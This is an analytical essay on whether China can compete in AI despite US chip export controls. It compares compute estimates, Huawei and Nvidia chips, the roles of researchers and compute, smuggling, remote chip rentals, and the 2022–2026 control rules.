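**Demand** matters to companies that sell to AI developers. According to Lim (2025), Huang expected China's AI chip market to reach $50 billion a year, which is only about 7% of the $743 billion that Yole Group expected the world to spend on all chips in 2025. Patel put Nvidia's revenue at $60 billion a quarter in April 2026, when it was selling almost nothing in China. If Nvidia had also won the whole $50 billion, China would have provided about a sixth of its sales. By Huang's estimate, American chip makers therefore have much less than 40% of their business at stake in China.

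The Chinese market could still matter more than its size suggests. The Chinese government has announced more than $150 billion in support for the country's chip industry. Some experts cited by the Congressional Research Service think China is repeating a method from other industries, subsidising companies in a closed home market until they can undercut foreign competitors abroad. This only requires a home market big enough to support a few large producers. China's is clearly big enough whether its share of world demand is 15% or 40%, so Huang's warning about Huawei doesn't depend on his 40% figure.

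**Manufacturing** matters to AI because data centres need transformers, cables, cooling equipment and power supplies as well as AI chips. China is the largest producer of electrical equipment by both sources' estimates, and mature chips control power in much of this equipment. A country with these industries can build power plants and data centres faster and more cheaply, which supports Huang's point about energy.

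Experience with mature chips also helps in making advanced ones, but the benefit shrinks with each generation. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who estimate that up to 80% of the technology overlaps between one generation of chip-making and the next. 28nm and 7nm are at least three generations apart. If 80% carries over each time, about half of a factory's knowledge and equipment at 28nm is still useful at 7nm (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). The other half of what is needed at 7nm includes some of the machines that export controls are meant to withhold.

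Mature chips are also cheap. They made up 88% of all chips sold in 2023 but only 40% of the value. If China made 60% of them, at average prices, they would give it about 24% of the world's chip sales by value. At its actual share of 34%, they give it about 14%. Neither figure includes advanced AI chips, which mature chips cannot replace in any quantity.

**Software and IT services** are the closest of these industries to building and selling AI models. China has only 2% of software publishing and 10% of IT services. But value added is a bad measure of China's models. A Chinese company may earn almost nothing from an open-weight model, so the model hardly appears in the statistics even if developers all over the world use it. An American laboratory that charges for a similar model adds its revenue, less what it pays for computing and other inputs, to the American total. The gap in sales between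 the two countries is therefore much larger than the gap between their models.

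## Can many researchers make up for fewer chips?

China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States, yet its best models seem to be only months behind. Good researchers are part of the reason, along with smuggled chips and training on American models' outputs. The chip shortage probably limits how widely China can use its models more than how good they are.

### How much compute China has

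Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, used customs records and included the chips that China makes itself.

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. They take the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second, divide it by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and multiply by the number of chips. A million chips that are each half as fast as an H100 count as 500,000 H100-equivalents.

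China's share is smaller if one counts only the compute its companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that they owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. The 5% excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then. Court cases and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of them. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

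If the estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were 3% of the world's stock, as Epoch AI says, the world had about 22 million. China had bought or made about 1.2 million legally, and smuggling raises its total to almost 1.9 million, or 8.5% of the world's stock. Its share would be about 7% with the low estimate of smuggling and 13% with the high one.

Chinese figures roughly agree with Epoch AI's figure of 1.2 million H100 equivalents. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a forecast that China would have 1,037 exaflops of 16-bit computing capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so the forecast is equivalent to about 1.05 million H100s.

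### Why published figures clash

Patel told Huang that China has a tenth as much computing power as the United States. He had switched from how much China can produce to how much it has, and these are very different.

| What is measured | China's position | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| New AI compute since 2022, by country | 10%, against 72% for the US | Epoch AI |
| Compute owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world's | Epoch AI |
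| The same, with smuggled chips | About 8.5% | Combined from two Epoch AI estimates |
| The ownership data, measured in electrical power | About 11% | Europe 2031 |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | Under 4% of Nvidia's | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's output in 2026, using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | About 0.5% of Nvidia's | Epoch AI |

Patel's estimate of a tenth is a little low for the compute China has and much too high for the compute it makes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 23 million. Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so all Chinese companies together would produce only about 1.1 million. The United States also has suppliers besides Nvidia. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

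Huang said that the United States has "100x more" compute than anywhere else. If that were true, China's share would be under 1%, and no estimate of its stock is that low. It would also undermine his argument that China already has plenty. He may have been exaggerating to reassure Patel that America was ahead. The closest real figure is the ratio of Nvidia's output to what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI puts that ratio at nearly 200 to one in 2026 and about 100 to one in 2028.

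The measurement in power comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* and probably gives China a larger share because Chinese chips use more electricity per calculation. Tao also cites an older Epoch AI estimate of 15% for China and 70% for the United States. Epoch AI says China's share has fallen over time, so the estimate's age may explain part of the difference.

At least one ranking of countries by computing capacity puts China below India, but this is evidence only of the ranking's coverage. Such rankings add up the data centres researchers have identified, and they have identified few in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese figures as lower bounds for the same reason, citing the "broader opacity" of data on Chinese computing.

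### Huawei's 910C and Nvidia's H200

Patel said the 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, has a third to half of the H200's performance. Huang answered that Chinese companies use twice as many chips. Both could be right, because the performance gap depends on the type of calculation.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that a system of 384 linked 910C chips delivers 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, or 0.78 petaflops per chip. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.) The H200 figures below are Nvidia's specifications, and the 910C's memory figures come from Epoch AI.

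| | Huawei 910C | Nvidia H200 | 910C as a share of H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers, petaflops | 0.78 | 0.99 | 79% |
| Speed with 8-bit floating-point numbers, petaflops | 0.78 | 1.98 | 39% |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.2 | 4.8 | 67% |
| Memory capacity, gigabytes | 128 | 141 | 91% |

Developers can often use less precise numbers without making a model noticeably worse. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit floating-point numbers doubles the H200's speed but doesn't speed up the 910C, because it doesn't support the 8-bit format and has to process those numbers as 16-bit ones.

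Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its memory. It matters most when a model writes an answer, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every few letters of text. It matters less when the model processes a user's question, because the chip can handle the whole question at once. A chip can therefore be fairly good at one part of running a model and poor at another.

These figures are also based on rated speeds. Chinese chips run on software that is "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so developers get less of the rated speed in practice.

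The 910C and the H200 are no longer Huawei's and Nvidia's best chips. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 does support 8-bit floating-point numbers, but at that precision it is only about half as fast as the H100. With 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. But if the best version of the 950 costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies might then be able to run models at a competitive cost, if they can get enough of the chips.

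### Small transistors and fast memory

Huawei depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading contract chip manufacturer. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print its finest patterns with older equipment in several passes. Its best process in mass production is 7nm and fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips.

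A chip designer can make up for larger transistors with a larger chip, but large chips are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of Huawei's phone processors, which measure 137 square millimetres, came out without defects, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would. This is probably why Huawei shrank the two main pieces of its AI chip from about 665 square millimetres each in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. At the same rate of defects, that would raise the share of pieces without defects from about 18% to 35%.

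SMIC is also slow. It takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Even so, SMIC can probably make enough processors for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced lines can process 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and reports that Huawei's AI chips need at most 20,000. These figures support Huang's statement to Patel that China has "plenty of logic", meaning processors rather than memory.

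He was on weaker ground when he said that China also has plenty of memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips on top of one another beside the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect. Much of it was an older type called HBM2E, which may be what Huang had in mind. Huawei used a large part of this stockpile in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with memory from four sources:

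| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The foreign stockpile, stretched by earlier smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. The 950PR uses no HBM but has half the 910C's bandwidth, and Huawei recommends it for the part of the work that needs the least bandwidth.

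Chinese HBM production is growing fast from almost nothing. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable HBM to be 73 times Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. But Nvidia's chips will get more compute from each gigabyte, so if Huawei relied on Chinese HBM, it would still make only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese factories, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

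These forecasts depend on guesses about smuggling, factory yields and demand for Nvidia's chips. But even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to China, the gap in 2028 would be more than 20 to one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar result with different numbers. It assumes that Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, and still finds that Huawei's output falls from 4% to 2% of Nvidia's. The world's new AI compute has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, so a supplier that only doubles its output each year provides a shrinking share of it.

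### Energy, bigger systems and better algorithms

Huang first argues that plentiful electricity lets China make up for weak chips by using more of them. A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one test of this claim. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. It has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

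China would need about 14 Horingers to match Colossus 2, which would cost around $91 billion. They would draw about 2,400 megawatts, which China could probably supply. But they would also need chips equivalent to almost 1.2 million H100s, more than Huawei's total output in 2026. Cheap electricity lowers the cost of running inefficient chips but doesn't increase the supply of chips.

Huang's second point is that Huawei, which began as a networking company, can link its chips into very large systems. Its 384-chip system already has almost twice the total speed of Nvidia's 72-chip one, because it has more than five times as many chips, each about a third as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* that Western analysts focus too much on single chips and too little on such systems.

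Linking slow chips together can make them capable of training a large model, but it doesn't increase the total number of chips available. A country that puts five times as many chips into each system can build only a fifth as many systems from the same supply.

Larger systems also bring problems. Huawei plans one with 8,192 chips, in which neighbouring chips have fast connections and distant ones share slower routes. Software has to keep closely related work on neighbouring chips, or the chips will spend much of their time waiting for data. In Nvidia's smaller system, any two chips can communicate at full speed. Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well its design works.

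Evidence from training runs is mixed. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan claimed that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese AI chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips can now train a very large model, though that alone would not put the model at the frontier.

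The best argument for Huang's view is that one laboratory needs only a small part of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic leave much of the world's supply to others. At the end of 2025, the American laboratory xAI had about as much compute as smugglers had brought into China. China's total was nearly three times that amount, which should be enough to supply at least one laboratory near the frontier.

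China's compute is spread across many companies, and some of it would be hard to bring together. Sellers of smuggled chips have described orders of 200 or 300, while training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips working together. The government could direct more chips to one laboratory, but it would have to take them from others.

Huang's third point depends on researchers. He says ordinary progress in chips is now only about 25% a year, while good computer science can make an algorithm ten times more efficient. One of his examples is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of a large model for each piece of text. He told Patel that Chinese researchers come up with very clever algorithms because they are short of compute.

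### Why researchers need compute

ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* replies that researchers need compute to find better algorithms in the first place. To test a new training method, a researcher has to train models with and without it and compare them. Many ideas fail, and some that work in small models fail in large ones. A laboratory with less compute can test fewer ideas, or has to test them on models too small to be a reliable guide.

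Patel made much the same argument, citing statements by the founder of DeepSeek and the leaders of Alibaba's Qwen team that compute is their bottleneck. Company leaders have some reason to exaggerate a shortage, since it excuses slow progress and might help them get more chips. But American laboratories, which have far more compute, also say it is their bottleneck.

In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith finds Huang's position incoherent. He asks why anyone would pay so much for Nvidia's chips if many old chips did the job just as well. He also notes that Huang describes Chinese researchers as "limited in compute" soon after saying that China has all the compute it needs.

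Huang could answer, without contradicting himself, that China has enough compute to reach a particular capability, such as finding security holes, and would still benefit from more. But then extra chips would help China reach that capability sooner or do more after reaching it, which was Patel's worry.

Better algorithms also help laboratories that have more chips. If a Chinese laboratory publishes a method that halves the cost of training, American laboratories can use it too, and they have about seven times as much compute. The Chinese laboratory's advantage lasts only while the method stays secret, and Chinese laboratories publish a lot.

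### A simple model

A small calculation can show how much depends on whether researchers can replace compute. It is only an illustration. Let *R* be China's researchers relative to the United States, *C* its relative compute, and *w* the weight of compute in research, between 0 and 1. Relative research output is then

*R*^(1 − *w*) × *C*^*w*

Among NeurIPS authors, China has 41 researchers for every 34 in the United States, so *R* is about 1.2. Patel's figure for compute makes *C* 0.1. The table also shows results for the broadest count of active researchers, in which China has 3.6 for each one in the United States. In the last row, every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra researchers without compute add nothing.

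| Weight of compute | Output with 1.2 times as many researchers | Output with 3.6 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fixed proportions | 0.10 | 0.10 |

China would match American output only if the weight of compute were below about 0.08 with the NeurIPS count, or no higher than 0.36 with the broad count. The NeurIPS count, used in the first column, is the better guide to frontier research because it is more selective. Using the newer estimate that China has about one-seventh of America's compute raises the middle figure in that column from 0.35 to 0.41.

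Laboratory spending gives a rough idea of the weight of compute. In this kind of model, a laboratory that spends its money well divides it between researchers and compute in proportion to their weights. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that research staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. If all the rest went on compute, its weight would be between 0.51 and 0.71. China's relative output would be 0.34 at the lower weight and 0.21 at the higher.

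Economists have also tried to measure directly how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is zero if the two must come in fixed proportions, is one in the formula above, and rises as replacement gets easier. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from about ten years of data on four leading laboratories. In the basic version of the estimate, researchers and compute replace each other easily. But in a second version, which allows for the fact that a realistic experiment needs more compute as frontier models grow, they hardly replace each other at all.

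If researchers and chips have equal weights, China's relative output would be 0.5 with an elasticity of substitution of two, and about 0.1 with an elasticity close to zero. Four laboratories are too few to settle which elasticity is right, but the lower one seems closer to China's situation, because its laboratories are trying to keep up with models that grow every year.

The formula leaves out ideas that cross borders, which may be its biggest fault. A country that started level with the United States and progressed at 35% of its pace would be 16 months behind after two years, and the gap would keep growing. Chinese laboratories don't seem to be that far behind.

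### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured a lag of four to seven months, but only on cyber tasks. Huang's estimate of about six months is similar.

None of these exactly measures China against the United States, because some open-weight models are American and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed. When American laboratories hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, comparing only the models that anyone can use makes China's lag look shorter than it is.

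Part of the closeness comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic is an interested party in this accusation because it supports export controls, and it identified the companies from its own data. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models gained from them.

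Still, distillation can save a great deal of compute, because the stronger model has already done the heavy computation needed to find good answers. A laboratory that relies on distillation can stay close behind the leader but will find it hard to move ahead, because it is learning from the leader's answers.

The lag is also short partly because Chinese researchers use American hardware. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China only around 2025. Smuggled chips, nearly all of them Nvidia's, made up about a third of China's total AI compute at the end of that year. Chinese researchers have therefore kept the lag short with a mixture of Chinese, legally imported and smuggled chips, and what they could do with Chinese chips alone is still unknown.

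### How many copies a country can run

A lag in months measures when a country gets a capability, but how much the country can do with it depends on compute. If the United States and China had the same model and used the same share of their compute to run it, the United States could run about seven copies for every one in China.

Patel worried about this when he compared a million automated hackers with a thousand. The actual ratio is much smaller than his thousand to one, and China could have many automated hackers. If each copy of a model needed the equivalent of eight H100s, all of China's compute at the end of 2025 could run more than 200,000 copies at once. This supports Huang's claim that China already has enough compute to be dangerous, but the United States would have far more copies to find and repair security holes.

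Compute shares may understate the American advantage in running models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference presumably comes from newer chips and systems better suited to this work, which are the ones China has the most trouble getting.

Sales are a rough measure of how much customers use each country's models. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and free open-weight models explain some of that gap, so part of it would remain even if China had all the chips it wanted.

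The number of copies could also affect how fast the models improve. As AI systems take over more of the work of designing and running experiments, a country with more compute in effect has more researchers. China's small lead in human researchers would then matter less.

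## What has happened when China was cut off?

American export controls have greatly reduced Nvidia's legal sales to China, but they have not cut China off from American chips. Chinese companies have smuggled them in and rented them abroad. Chinese chipmakers have also won many of the customers Nvidia lost. When Washington allowed sales of a much better chip in 2026, Beijing kept most of the chips out.

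### From the first rules to the H20

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded two limits, one on its performance and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. BIS measures performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), and the limit was 4,800. Nvidia slowed down the chip's connections, left the processor almost unchanged, and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

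BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the connection test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only 2,368 but has faster memory than the H100, so it is poor at training models but good at running them. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and started granting them that August.

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

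### Washington says yes to the H200, Beijing mostly says no

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), exports to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The H200 scores almost seven times as high as the H20, for which the same administration had demanded licences nine months earlier.

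Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The US was already granting licences to a wider group of buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had also pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

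Beijing was probably the main obstacle. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips, under import licences granted case by case. According to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, the American licences seem to have allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that by November several Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while about 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

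An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had half as much computing power as all the AI chips China had legally bought or made by the end of 2025. That is nearly as much as Epoch AI thinks had been smuggled into China by then.

On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping these chips. Colette Kress, who was running the company during Huang's brief absence as chief executive, told analysts that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason for the halt. The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because that would be only $4,000 per chip, and an H200 costs several times as much. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sales in that quarter, or the 600,000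 figure may be too high.

### Nvidia's share of the market

In Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in four years. By October he put it at zero. These are his own estimates, and he was using them to argue against US export controls. Nvidia's annual reports show a more gradual decline.

| Financial year ending in January | Sales to China and Hong Kong | Share of Nvidia's revenue |
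|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% |
| 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% |
| 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% |

Nvidia's sales to China nearly tripled between the year to January 2023 and the year to January 2025, although US export controls were in force for almost all of that period. Its market share could still fall because the market was growing even faster. Sales collapsed later in 2025, when the US required a licence to export the H20 and Beijing campaigned against buying it.

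If China had still accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue in the last of these years, it would have bought about $34 billion of chips, twice as much as it did. That is probably an upper limit, because American demand for AI chips grew exceptionally fast, which would have reduced China's share anyway, and the 2022 figure includes many chips for video games.

Huang's "zero" also never included smuggled chips, and it was out of date by late 2026. Sales of $2.4 billion a quarter come to $9.6 billion a year, almost a fifth of the $50 billion market he expected.

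Chinese suppliers have grown quickly. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer of AI chips, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan (about $400 million) in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. Even so, Huawei's expected revenue is less than a quarter of the $50 billion market that Huang says Nvidia lost, so Chinese suppliers have not yet come close to filling it.

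### Smuggled chips

Some smuggling is proven. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, some of them to China.

The suspected cases are much larger. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company at the centre of the inquiries into Nvidia, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and the US government has confirmed a criminal investigation, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Nobody has publicly established how many of those chips reached China. ChinaTalk also cites a New York Times investigation into Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which supplied data centres with more than $5 billion of American technology.

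Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang told Bloomberg in November 2025 that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, although the company's top lawyer had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list that June. Huang says he learned of the listing only later. On 1 December 2026 he told two House committees in private that some American AI chips had been diverted, according to a Democratic congressman quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

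Two days later Huang went further, telling the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee says in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped selling them. His earlier denials are therefore poor evidence about the scale of smuggling. He now says that no company can stop smuggling alone.

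### Rented chips

Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and most companies understood it to be legal. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether that included renting. As demand for chips fell in China, it rose in Southeast Asia, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now holds that such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

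ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026, and a third of the compute in clusters big enough to train the most advanced models. It puts the rented chips at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which implies a total of about 6 million. Epoch AI's estimates would give a smaller total of about 4.2 million: almost 1.9 million at the end of 2025, about 1.1 million that Chinese companies were likely to make in 2026, and ChinaTalk's 1.2 million rented. The rented share would then be nearer 30%.

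BIS issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. The BIS press release (2026) says, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that the data centre gives Chinese companies access to chips with a combined performance score of more than 12 million, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Dividing by the H100's score gives about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. To limit smuggling, the rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company.

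In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of the rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop about half of the rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the title. This is the delay in reaching a given amount of compute, and the delay to China's AI models would probably be shorter.

Enforcement could easily fall below that level. The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on TikTok. The company that runs the two largest Malaysian sites gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Much of the computing power at those sites could therefore be exempt, and an inspector would struggle to tell whether a chip was ranking videos or training a model.

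Access was already getting harder before the rule. Nvidia stopped selling to about half of its Asian buyers in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia. This would have nearly doubled the rented total, but BIS returned the applications without a decision.

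### What would have happened anyway?

It is hard to find a Chinese model that the controls clearly delayed. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R2, which the company had planned to release in May 2025. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that problems training it on Huawei's chips had delayed it. But the newspaper also reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use those chips, so Beijing's policy was partly responsible. ChinaTalk reports that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has found signs that four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Blackwell chips are newer than the H200, and Washington has never approved their sale to China, so if DePue is right, the laboratories must have rented or smuggled them.

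China would have built AI chips without any American controls. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. Huawei launched a capable AI chip, the first Ascend 910, in 2019.

If Huang's 95% figure is right, that policy had won Chinese chipmakers few customers after about seven years, and Nvidia still had almost the whole market. Chinese companies preferred Nvidia's chips, partly because their software already ran on them. The controls gave those companies a strong reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and made it much easier for Beijing to argue for self-reliance. So Huang is probably right that the controls helped Huawei find buyers sooner.

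They also kept a lot of compute out of China. A Chinese company that would have bought an H100 in 2024 had to buy an H20 with about a seventh of the speed, smuggle or rent a better chip, or wait for one from Huawei. Huawei has gained customers, but so far it cannot make enough chips to serve them, so its gain does not make up for the lost compute.

When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 in China, Beijing closed the market to protect its own suppliers. This is an imperfect test of what happens when controls end, because by 2026 Chinese officials had seen the United States change its rules repeatedly and had good reason not to depend on American chips again. Selling freely from the beginning might have kept China on Nvidia's technology for longer, but selling now does not seem to bring it back, which is a problem for Huang's proposal to compete in China.

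### Machines for making chips

A country denied chips by another government can try to make its own, but that is much harder if it is denied the machines for making them too. Only a few companies, most of them American, Dutch or Japanese, make the most advanced chip-making equipment. One of them, the Dutch company ASML, is the only commercial supplier of extreme-ultraviolet machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to ship one to China.

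The October 2022 rules barred American companies and engineers from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own restrictions in 2023, which covered some of the better models of ASML's older, deep-ultraviolet machines. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of about two dozen more kinds of equipment and of high-bandwidth memory.

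Chinese factories used the time before each restriction to stock up on chipmaking equipment. ASML's sales to China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to more than €10 billion in 2024. Most of the machines were legal to sell and suitable for mainstream chips, but some can also be used to make 7nm chips. The equipment controls therefore came too late to prevent 7nm production in China.

Controls on chipmaking equipment seem to have worked much better at smaller process sizes. China's best factories are still at 7nm, and Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. This is stronger evidence that controls work than anything that has happened to sales of finished chips. Smugglers can carry chips in a suitcase, but an extreme-ultraviolet machine is the size of a bus and needs the manufacturer's engineers to keep it running.

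Huawei also got around its lack of chipmaking machines by using an intermediary to have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make more than 2 million of the main processor pieces for its AI chips, according to a 2025 CSIS estimate. In January 2025, BIS responded by requiring manufacturers to assume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show this if BIS has not approved the chip's designer (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi, ChinaTalk reports, citing the Financial Times. BIS probably did not intend to target phone makers.

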